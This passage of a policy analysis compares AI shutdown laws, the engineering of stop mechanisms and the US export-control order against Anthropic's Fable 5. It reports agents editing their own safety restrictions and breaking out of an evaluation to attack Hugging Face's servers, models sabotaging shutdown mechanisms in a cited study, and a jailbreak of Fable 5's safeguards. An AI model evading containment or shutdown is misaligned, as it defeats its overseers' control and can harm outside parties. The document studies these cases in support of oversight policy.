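A hypothetical incident illustrates the differences. A company offers a coding agent to customers in the United States and the EU. The computing used to train the underlying model would cost $150 million at cloud prices, and the model earned $600 million last year. On day 0, the company finds that the agent has edited, without authorisation, a file meant to stop it from connecting to outside servers. Nobody has been hurt. The company tells officials the same day, and all three laws are in force.

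#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The model meets both financial tests, $100 million in computing and $500 million in revenue, and the company offers it to customers as a hosted service. A new model would be a less clear example, because the revenue must come from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and a model launched in January would have earned nothing the year before. The department could argue that the new model belonged to the same technology as its predecessor, or change the definition by rule.

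The agent's conduct closely matches one of the bill's examples, the unauthorised alteration of safety restrictions. But the examples illustrate a system pursuing an unintended goal. If the agent changed the file to finish a task that a customer had given it, the company could argue in court that the goal was intended and only the method was wrong. The department probably has the better argument, since the bill names this behaviour and does not require harm.

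The Secretary could issue an order on day 0. Disconnecting the agent from the internet or suspending it until engineers had restored the restriction would be easy to justify. Shutting down the model for every customer, including those who only use it to edit text, would be harder to defend as proportionate. The company would have until day 2 to ask for reconsideration. If it asked on day 2, the department would have until day 7 to answer, and the deadline for going to court would be day 60.

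#### The FRONTIER Act

Under this bill, the first question is how many operations the training took, because cost and revenue do not determine whether the emergency power applies. A rough estimate is:

operations = (computing budget ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × useful operations per second

A model can be expensive enough for the AI Kill Switch Act but use too little computation for the FRONTIER Act, whose threshold is 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, $150 million buys 75 million chip-hours, or about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is just above the threshold. At $3 an hour, the same money buys about 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below it.

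If the model qualifies, the Secretary of Commerce has to show how the edited file could lead to a catastrophe. An agent that can now reach outside servers but is mediocre at hacking poses no obvious risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The case is much stronger if tests show that it can break into hospital networks or payment systems on its own. The Secretary would need evidence of what the model can do, which the incident alone does not provide.

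With that evidence, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on day 0 if there was no time for notice. The company would have until day 10 to apply for a hearing. If it did not apply, the Secretary could issue a final order as early as day 11, and that order would expire around day 101. If it applied on the last day and the Secretary used all the available time, a final order might come on day 45 and last until day 135. Either could be renewed, but the company could end the matter much sooner by fixing the agent.

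#### The EU AI Act

At either chip price, the model exceeds 10²⁵ operations, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. The Commission could use interim measures on day 0 if it had a prima facie case that the company had broken the law. A developer does not automatically break the law when its agent misbehaves. If staff had warned that the agent could edit its own controls and managers had ignored them, the company might well have breached its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission would have a weaker case if the company had tested the controls carefully and had not expected the failure.

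Even without an infringement, the Commission could consider restricting the model under Article 93. If the company had 10 working days to respond, an ordinary measure could come no earlier than about day 14, though an urgent one could come sooner. A more likely result is a structured dialogue in which the company promises to move the restriction on the agent to a separate system that the agent cannot edit. The Commission could then make that promise binding.

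| | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model qualify? | Yes, on computing cost and revenue | Only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations | Yes; above 10²⁵ operations |
| Does the incident qualify? | Probably, as a loss-of-control scenario | Only with evidence of a possible catastrophe | If a restriction is necessary and appropriate, or for interim measures, if there is urgency and an apparent infringement |
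| Earliest order | Day 0 | Day 0, if there is no time for notice | Day 0 if urgent; otherwise about day 14 |
| First chance of review | Petition by day 2; answer within five days | Application by day 10; decision within 30 days | Response before the measure, or afterwards if urgent |
| When the order expires | No fixed date | Day 45 at the latest, unless a final order follows | No fixed date |
| Maximum civil penalty for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

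If the company had no other income, 3% of its turnover would be $18 million, less than the maximum penalty for a single day of defiance under the AI Kill Switch Act. Penalties for a month of defiance under that bill could equal the model's revenue for a year. The Commission would also take longer to impose a fine, because it must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings in writing.

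The example assumes that the company reports the incident at once. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, it would have 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, so without a tip from an employee or customer, officials might issue their first order more than two weeks later. They would also have less reason to issue one if the company restored the restriction before reporting.

### The Hugging Face breach

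The sponsors of both House bills cited the July breach when they introduced the bills. According to Law360, the AI Kill Switch Act's sponsors pointed to the "inadvertent and autonomous hack". Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that an advanced system had broken out of "its own developer's testing environment".

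OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers an attack that ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI traced it to its own agents and took steps to contain them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation had joined the attack, and concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to work out how the test's scoring worked.

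For a week after the attack ended, officials would not have known which developer to order to stop. By the time OpenAI knew, it was already containing the agents. Being able to issue an order within an hour would have made little difference, because the delay was in finding the source.

Reporting duties would have started too late to shorten that delay. Counting from 20 July, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July and the AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline on 4 August. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, before either deadline.

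#### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have applied?

The first difficulty is that the model was unreleased. A company falls under the bill if it operates a powerful system, offers "such technology" to others and earns enough from it. Broadband Breakfast reads this as covering only systems offered to third parties, which would exclude an unreleased model.

Under another possible reading, OpenAI could qualify as a company because of the models it already sells. An incident involving any of its sufficiently expensive models, including an unreleased one, might then count, because the bill defines a covered technology only by its computing cost. This reading fits the bill's purpose better but is harder to reconcile with the word "such", which ties the company's customers and revenue to the same technology.

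The second difficulty is the exclusion of "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast, citing Roll Call, reports that OpenAI said the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". OpenAI could argue that the agents were still being tested on their hacking skills, even if they looked for the answers where they should not have. METR's conclusion about the agents' motive somewhat supports this argument.

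The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". Hugging Face's servers were outside any environment OpenAI controlled, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and that phrase does not clearly require a controlled environment. The department would therefore have to persuade a court that a test stops being a test when it reaches an outsider's computers. Congress could add this sensible rule to the bill in one sentence.

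#### Would the FRONTIER Act have applied?

The FRONTIER Act fits the breach better. It covers development and internal use, so OpenAI could not have argued that the model was exempt because it was unreleased. The emergency power also has no exception for testing. Under the Act, an autonomous cyberattack can create a catastrophic risk if humans are not meaningfully overseeing it.

The Secretary of Commerce would still have had to show a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. A very large loss is conceivable because many companies download models and code from Hugging Face, so an attacker who tampered with popular files could harm many businesses. However, the Secretary would have needed evidence that these agents could cause such a loss, and an attempt to learn how a test scored them is weaker evidence of that than an attempt to spread malicious code.

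The Secretary would also have had to show that the risk remained after OpenAI began containing the agents. If the company had shut them down and fixed the flaw in its test environment, there might have been nothing left to suspend. If it planned to resume similar tests with the same weak isolation, the Secretary could have prohibited those tests until OpenAI installed specified safeguards. That could have prevented a second attack, but the order would have come too late to prevent the first.

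#### Would the EU rules have applied?

The Commission could not have acted in July, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August and the Implementing Regulation took effect on 10 August. Even today, its powers would be poorly suited to the same breach, because restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability on the market, and this model was not yet on the market. If the Commission found an apparent infringement, it could try to use interim measures to stop the model's release in the EU, but that would not stop the company from running more tests.

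#### Proposals to prevent another breach

Some members of Congress have since looked for rules that would apply before an incident. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A containment rule could, for example, require a developer to isolate a hacking test from the internet and have someone check the isolation before the test began.

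According to Lau and colleagues' summary of a Politico report, Trahan's planned rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Those changes could give officials better warning of risky work inside a company. It is unclear from the proposals described in the summary whether section 8 itself will change.

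## Shutdown capability as an engineering requirement

A company that receives a shutdown order needs the technical means to obey it. The developer of a frontier model loads copies onto thousands of chips, often in several data centres and sometimes on a cloud company's servers. Customers, staff and other software all send requests to these copies, so stopping the model takes several separate steps.

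### How a developer stops a hosted model

To halt inference, engineers first block new requests in the software that routes them to available servers. They then have to end the work in progress. A chatbot finishes most replies within a minute or so, but an AI agent may work for hours, so a company that only blocked new requests could leave agents running for the rest of the day. The company also needs an up-to-date list of every server that holds a copy of the model.

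Accounts and API keys give finer control. A key is a string of characters that works like a password, and cancelling it cuts off one customer without affecting the others. This suits cases where one customer is misusing a sound model, but it does little about a fault in the model that affects everyone, and a banned user may return under another name.

Shutting down an agent takes a further step because agents act through other programs. Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends the message. Engineers can therefore stop the agent by revoking that program's passwords, closing its accounts or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces. But some of those passwords may belong to the customer, and tasks the agent has already set up may continue. If it has scheduled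 a hundred payments for the next morning, the bank will make them unless somebody cancels them.

The company must also stop the copies it runs internally. Engineers can pause a training run and save its latest state, but staff may be using other versions to write code or run automated tests. The Hugging Face attack came from one of those tests, so a switch that cut off only paying customers would have left the agents running.

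Some customers cannot safely lose the service without warning. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that developers agree on fallbacks with these customers in advance. An earlier version of the model is an obvious choice, but the customer has to test it beforehand, because software built around the new version may fail with the old one.

The order of the steps can matter too. Perez compares shutting down an AI system to closing a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or leak that operators want to prevent. An agent moving a company's records between databases might likewise do more damage by stopping halfway than by finishing the batch. Engineers may therefore want both a controlled stop and an immediate one.

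The company will often not need to shut down the whole model. O'Brien and colleagues describe four milder measures: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing a capability and prohibiting a type of use. In one of their fictional cases, agents built on a company's model help to destabilise a small country. The company restores an hourly limit on prompts, which interrupts the agents, but exempts pre-approved customers such as emergency services.

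A company can use these measures only if it has already built them. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company withdrew both models from all users. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that it did so because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

Engineers also have to put the controls where the model cannot reach them. Perez cites an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that outrank a user's message, made most of them more likely to resist.

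These tasks were artificial, and Perez notes that the rate was about 16% in a separate benchmark of realistic, harmless situations. But a stop that fails even one time in six is a poor safeguard. The company should be able to cut off a model through ordinary software that the model has no permission to change.

### What the shutdown clauses require

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, concern stopping a system while it is running. The other four deal with matters such as suspending a service.

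#### "Full shutdown" in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed SB 1047, had the widest definition of shutdown. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included exact copies, lightly fine-tuned versions and copies combined with other software.

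The bill would have required the developer to have this capability before it started training the model. The developer would have had to be able to act "promptly", which the bill did not define. The developer would also have had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in its safety protocol and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The attorney general could have read the full protocol and sued over a violation, but could not have ordered a shutdown without going to court. The main fines would have applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for a later violation. A developer that lacked a working shutdown mechanism but had caused no such harm or threat would mainly have risked a court order to build one.

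SB 1047 would also have required owners of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or operate models, if the customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. The cluster owner could then have stopped a model if the developer could not or would not act.

#### The stop button in Article 14

The EU's requirement applies to high-risk AI systems rather than frontier models. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state.

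The safe state depends on the product. A lift should stop at a floor and open its doors, while a program that scores loan applications can just stop scoring. If a bank employee noticed that the program was rejecting everyone from one district, the bank could stop it and decide the applications by hand. The general-purpose model that the program runs on would keep running for its other users.

Article 14 gives no public authority the power to use the stop button or order anyone else to use it. Perez points out that the article also doesn't specify what evidence would justify a stop. Article 26(5) requires the business using the system to suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a risk, but the business makes that judgment. The EU has postponed the requirement for a stop function, along with other duties for high-risk systems, to at least December 2027.

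#### Graduated steps in the AI Kill Switch Act

Subsection (b) of the AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue a rule within 90 days of enactment. The rule would require companies to be able to shut a system down completely or suspend risky accounts and patterns of use. Failing to maintain these capabilities could cost a company up to $2 million a day, a tenth of the maximum for defying an emergency order.

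The graduated steps are less certain. Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes the bill as requiring developers to be able to throttle a system as well as suspend it or shut it down. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives tells the Secretary only to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a term much like the one O'Brien and colleagues use. Its steps are:

- throttling the model's speed, its users' access or its computing power;
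- disabling or restricting a capability;
- suspending the system;
- shutting it down;
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

The framework would apply when there was evidence of a "credible risk" of a covered incident, whereas an emergency order can be issued only after an incident has happened. The Secretary could therefore require companies to have measures ready for an earlier stage of a crisis. It is less clear whether the rule could make a company use them, because the bill's wording covers requiring a capability.

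The bill does not mention training runs, set a maximum time for a shutdown or require drills, although the Secretary might add these details. The government would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system, so companies might have to comply with the binding rule three months before those standards were published.

California's SB 1047 would also have applied earlier in a model's life than the federal AI Kill Switch Act. It would have required a shutdown capability before training began, whereas the federal bill covers a company only once its technology is on sale and earning substantial revenue. By then many customers may depend on the technology, and adding a stop function to a product already in use is usually harder than designing one at the start.

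### Montana's abandoned requirement

Montana considered a shutdown requirement for AI in critical infrastructure and then dropped it. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required any business using AI to control a critical infrastructure facility to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. The business would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI.

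Legislative records show that the bill's own sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, requested the amendment that replaced "shutdown capabilities" in the bill's title with "a risk management policy". The final law requires only that the business write a reasonable policy after deploying the system, and that the policy consider a recognised framework such as NIST's. That framework discusses deactivating AI systems, so a policy could include a shutdown plan, but the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) does not require one.

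The law's short description is outdated and inaccurate. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), which records that the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, still describes it as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

The amended law may make a future shutdown rule slightly harder to defend. It limits government restrictions on computing to those that serve a compelling interest, and the original bill listed the ability to shut down AI in critical infrastructure as one such interest. The version the Montana Legislature passed instead lists having a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so the state could still argue that shutdown capability qualifies, but without express support in the text.

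### Where the capability fails

A developer can stop only the copies of a model that it controls, not those that others run from published weights. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their proposals because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through an interface or hosted service, so it would not cover a developer that only published weights.

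The same limit applies to stolen weights. A thief could run a copy on rented servers under a false name, and the developer would have no account to close. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests tracing a runaway system through its IP addresses, which identify machines on the internet, and using tools that recognise AI-written text. It describes shutdown as relatively straightforward while a system remains in data centres. Officials would still need to identify the data centre running the system.

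SB 1047's rule for computing clusters would have helped only partly against the theft of a model, because it applied to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model. Running a finished model takes far less, so a thief who rented a few dozen chips might never have reached that threshold.

Customers may also run copies with the developer's permission. A bank or defence ministry might insist on keeping a model on its own computers to protect confidential data. The developer can cancel the licence, but unless it has built in a remote shutdown control, the customer has to turn the model off. Customers may have good reason to refuse such a control, since whoever operated it could interrupt their work.

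Shutting down an AI system can also cause harm. Perez imagines an AI system that manages a country's electricity and diverts power to its own computers, cutting off the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Turning off the AI does not restart the plants, which need days to recover. Both SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act mention the risk to critical infrastructure, but a company or official who considers that risk still has to choose between the danger of shutting the system down and the danger of leaving it running, a choice that a tested fallback makes much easier.

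The fastest switch cannot help with harm that nobody has noticed. The time it takes to stop a system has three parts:

time to stop = time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out the stop

Suppose 500 agents each take 20 actions a minute, or 10,000 in total. Cutting the final stage of a shutdown from two minutes to one prevents 10,000 actions. If nobody notices the problem for six hours, the agents will have taken 3.6 million. After the Hugging Face breach, the longest delay also came before the final stage, in finding out whose agents were responsible.

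Some failures are hard to notice because no single step looks wrong. An assistant with permission to tidy a shared folder might merge two files, archive some old ones, and then delete a colleague's work. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps before they occurred. This is encouraging, but a warning helps only if someone is watching or the system can pause itself.

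### Comparing the mandate with the power

An engineering mandate reduces this delay mainly by shortening the time a company needs to carry out a shutdown. Giving officials the power to order a shutdown mainly affects how long the decision takes, because they can act when the company hesitates.

| | Engineering mandate | Power to order a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to stop the model | The developer, or the business using the system | A public authority |
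| When it acts | Before an incident, when the company builds and tests the controls | After officials learn of a danger and make the finding that the law requires |
| What it costs in quiet times | Engineers' time, drills and spare capacity for fallbacks | Little for the developer; the authority needs expert staff on call |
| What evidence it needs | Proof that the controls work | Proof that the incident or risk meets the legal trigger |
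| How someone can abuse it | A hacker or insider can trigger a stop or disable the controls | Officials can punish a company or favour its competitor |

It is much easier to verify that a company can shut down a model than to justify ordering it to do so. An inspector can ask the company to shut down a test copy during a routine inspection and time how long it takes, without anyone having to agree on how dangerous the model is. To justify a shutdown order, officials have to show that an incident has occurred or that a catastrophe is possible, often while the facts are still unclear.

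Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act also say the mandate would pay for itself. In the statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. If he is right, most large developers already have a reason to build the controls, and the mandate matters mainly for a company that would otherwise neglect them. Perez compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none commits the company to halting a model that is already running. The companies can withdraw models, but they have published no promise that customers and officials could hold them to.

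A central off switch is also an attractive target for attackers. In 2017, according to Perez, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the safety controllers meant to shut the plant down. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. An attacker with similar access to an AI company could cut off every customer at once, or disable the switch before launching another attack.

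The switch must also verify the identity of the person using it. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A company can reduce this risk by requiring two authorised employees to approve a full shutdown, although this delays the shutdown if one of them is unavailable.

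A power to order shutdowns is more open to political abuse than a requirement that developers be able to carry them out. An administration that disliked a company could treat a minor incident as grounds for a long shutdown, while leaving a friendlier competitor alone. A requirement that applies equally to all large developers gives officials less room for such favoritism. The AI Kill Switch Act makes this distinction slightly less clear, because companies would need the ability to suspend users whom the Secretary identified as likely to break the law. This requirement would not by itself oblige a company to suspend anyone, but it would make a later order to do so easier to carry out.

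### Four combinations of capability and authority

Perez tried to find out whether the capability or the authority to stop an AI system is more often missing. He had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept.

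When a harm could have been stopped but was not, the obstacle depended on the type of harm. In cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, someone usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear legal authority to do so. With robots, vehicles and AI agents, the technical means were more often missing.

The 80% figure probably overstates the problem, because faults that companies stop early may never appear in a public database. The judgments about what somebody could have done also came from language models, and were often based on brief reports. The difference between types of harm is still a good reason to treat capability and authority as separate problems.

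#### Capability without authority

If a developer can stop its model but no official can order it to, the developer decides whether to stop it. SB 1047 would usually have left that decision to the developer, unless the attorney general persuaded a court to intervene. Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, signatories promise to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, but the signatories themselves judge whether the risks are acceptable. The Commission can sometimes overrule them using its separate power under Article 93.

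A developer has advantages in deciding when to shut down a model, because its engineers know the model best and can act within minutes without having to prove a case to anyone. But the company bears all the losses from a shutdown, while other people may suffer much of the harm if the model keeps running. O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer may fear legal claims, damage to its reputation and the loss of customers to competitors that don't shut down their models.

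Developers can make good shutdown decisions, especially in a clear emergency, when a company has strong reasons to protect itself as well as the public. The decision is harder when a model might be dangerous but the evidence will take another month to collect. An outside decision-maker can weigh the danger to the public without losing revenue for every day the model is off.

#### Authority without capability

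A company can promptly obey a shutdown order only if it already has the controls to carry it out. Suppose officials order a company to stop its agents from using the internet but leave the chatbot running. If the two products share servers and network connections, and engineers have never built a way to separate them, building one may take days. Until then, the company must either disobey the order or turn off both products.

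South Korea comes close to this combination. Under the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, a separate law from the AI Basic Act, the science minister may only recommend that companies build in an emergency shutdown. But the head of any central government agency can require a company to activate one to prevent imminent harm to people. The company must comply unless it has "good cause" not to, and a company that never built a shutdown function could argue that not having one is good cause.

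Heavy fines for disobedience partly solve the problem, because they give a company that expects an order a reason to prepare for it. A penalty of $20 million a day would probably lead most developers to build at least a basic switch. But fines work less well on a company that underestimates the risk, and the government discovers the mistake during the emergency. Officials could still have the data centre disconnected, but that would also cut off any unrelated services running there.

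#### Both capability and authority

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, has the most complete national arrangement in Perez's survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must use technical measures to fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension or recall. Officials can therefore act if the company hesitates, and the company should have the means to comply.

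Somebody still has to notice the danger and be willing to act. Perez gives the example of a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts railway station in February 2026. People walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling passengers to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

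Two accidents are too few to prove that the campaign made the difference, but they suggest why drills matter. An official who has never issued an order may spend hours looking for the right form or asking a superior for permission. A joint exercise between the authority and the developer would show both sides who has to call whom, but it would not help with copies of the model that neither controls.

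#### Neither capability nor authority

When nobody can shut down an AI system and nobody has the authority to order a shutdown, the people it harms have to protect themselves. Hugging Face did this in July, when its security team stopped an intrusion before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. A small hospital or town council might not have been able to stop it.

Widely copied open weights come closest to this situation. The police can arrest someone who uses a copy to commit a crime, and a cloud company can close that person's account, but other copies will remain. Perez therefore argues that governments should also prepare for failed attempts to stop an AI system. A water company, for example, should be able to run its pumps by hand.

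## Powers borrowed from other laws

No US federal law lets an official take a frontier model off the market because it is dangerous. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a 2018 export-control law to much the same effect, and two of Anthropic's models were offline for more than two weeks. Other parts of the government have used laws on defence production, military purchasing and consumer protection to get information from AI developers or pressure them.

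### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The public got Fable 5, with filters that block dangerous hacking requests. A small group of trusted organisations got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected.

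That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way to get past the model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

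The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

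Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it cut off all of them, although Lutnick had not ordered a shutdown.

### How an "is informed" letter works

Export controls normally rest on published rules that set licence requirements for all exporters, based on the goods and their destination. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for a particular export, effective immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and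 chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, often before issuing a public rule.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), an export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before.

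The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as exporting it to that person's home country. A Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa would therefore have needed a licence to use Fable 5.

It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. Fable 5's users received neither. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

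The department could reply that repeated access lets a foreign laboratory copy a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat session a deemed export.

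*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more favourable to the government and calls its legal framework plausible on its face. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might count as technology. But this argument supports controls on particular answers better than a ban on access to the whole model, and Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. BIS's case is clearest for controlling the weights, though ordinary customers never receive them.

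Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to rule. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and a wilful violation of export-control law can carry up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum in the FRONTIER Act. Few managers would take that risk to defend a product launch, so a legally weak order can be as effective as a strong one.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

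The government has publicly justified its action by pointing to what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. An administration official told Axios that no other company's model reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why only Anthropic received a letter.

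Officials also had earlier reasons to distrust the company's control over access. They had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the developer quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. This history fits the concern about foreign intelligence services in Lutnick's letter better than the jailbreak does.

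Anthropic disputed both the danger and the process in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the jailbreak narrow because it unlocked one kind of task and left the wider safeguards in place. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed mainly involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and it turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company also complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

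After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic listed, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day.

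These tests are good evidence that the technique, as Amazon reported it, gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But they come from the company whose product was at stake, and they do not rule out that someone could have extended the technique to more dangerous tasks. UK AISI had made some progress towards this. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes one of its researchers as saying that the institute got malicious answers from Fable 5 within hours and, after two more days, sometimes got it to carry out several harmful steps as an agent.

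The administration could have published its own evidence but did not. When a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. But according to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers do not seem to have shared the alarm, and the public evidence for a worldwide ban looks weak.

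### Lifting the restrictions

Lutnick imposed the licence requirement "until further notice", and officials gave different accounts of what would end it. One told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks. Anthropic could not meet that condition itself. Sacks, however, said that the next move was Anthropic's. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Probably nobody could meet that condition, since many security experts consider such safeguards impossible with current methods.

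On 26 June, Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 again. The permission included their foreign staff and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the original order.

He lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

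In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. The government therefore gained continuing influence over Anthropic's future models, which it would not have gained by only requiring Anthropic to fix one jailbreak.

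A purpose-built law such as the FRONTIER Act would have entitled Anthropic to the evidence against it and a written statement of what it had to fix. The Secretary would also have needed to show a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, which a handful of minor software flaws would not have established. But the Act might not have ended the ban any sooner, since it gives the Secretary up to 30 days to decide a developer's application for a hearing, and Lutnick lifted the whole order in 18 days.

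### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

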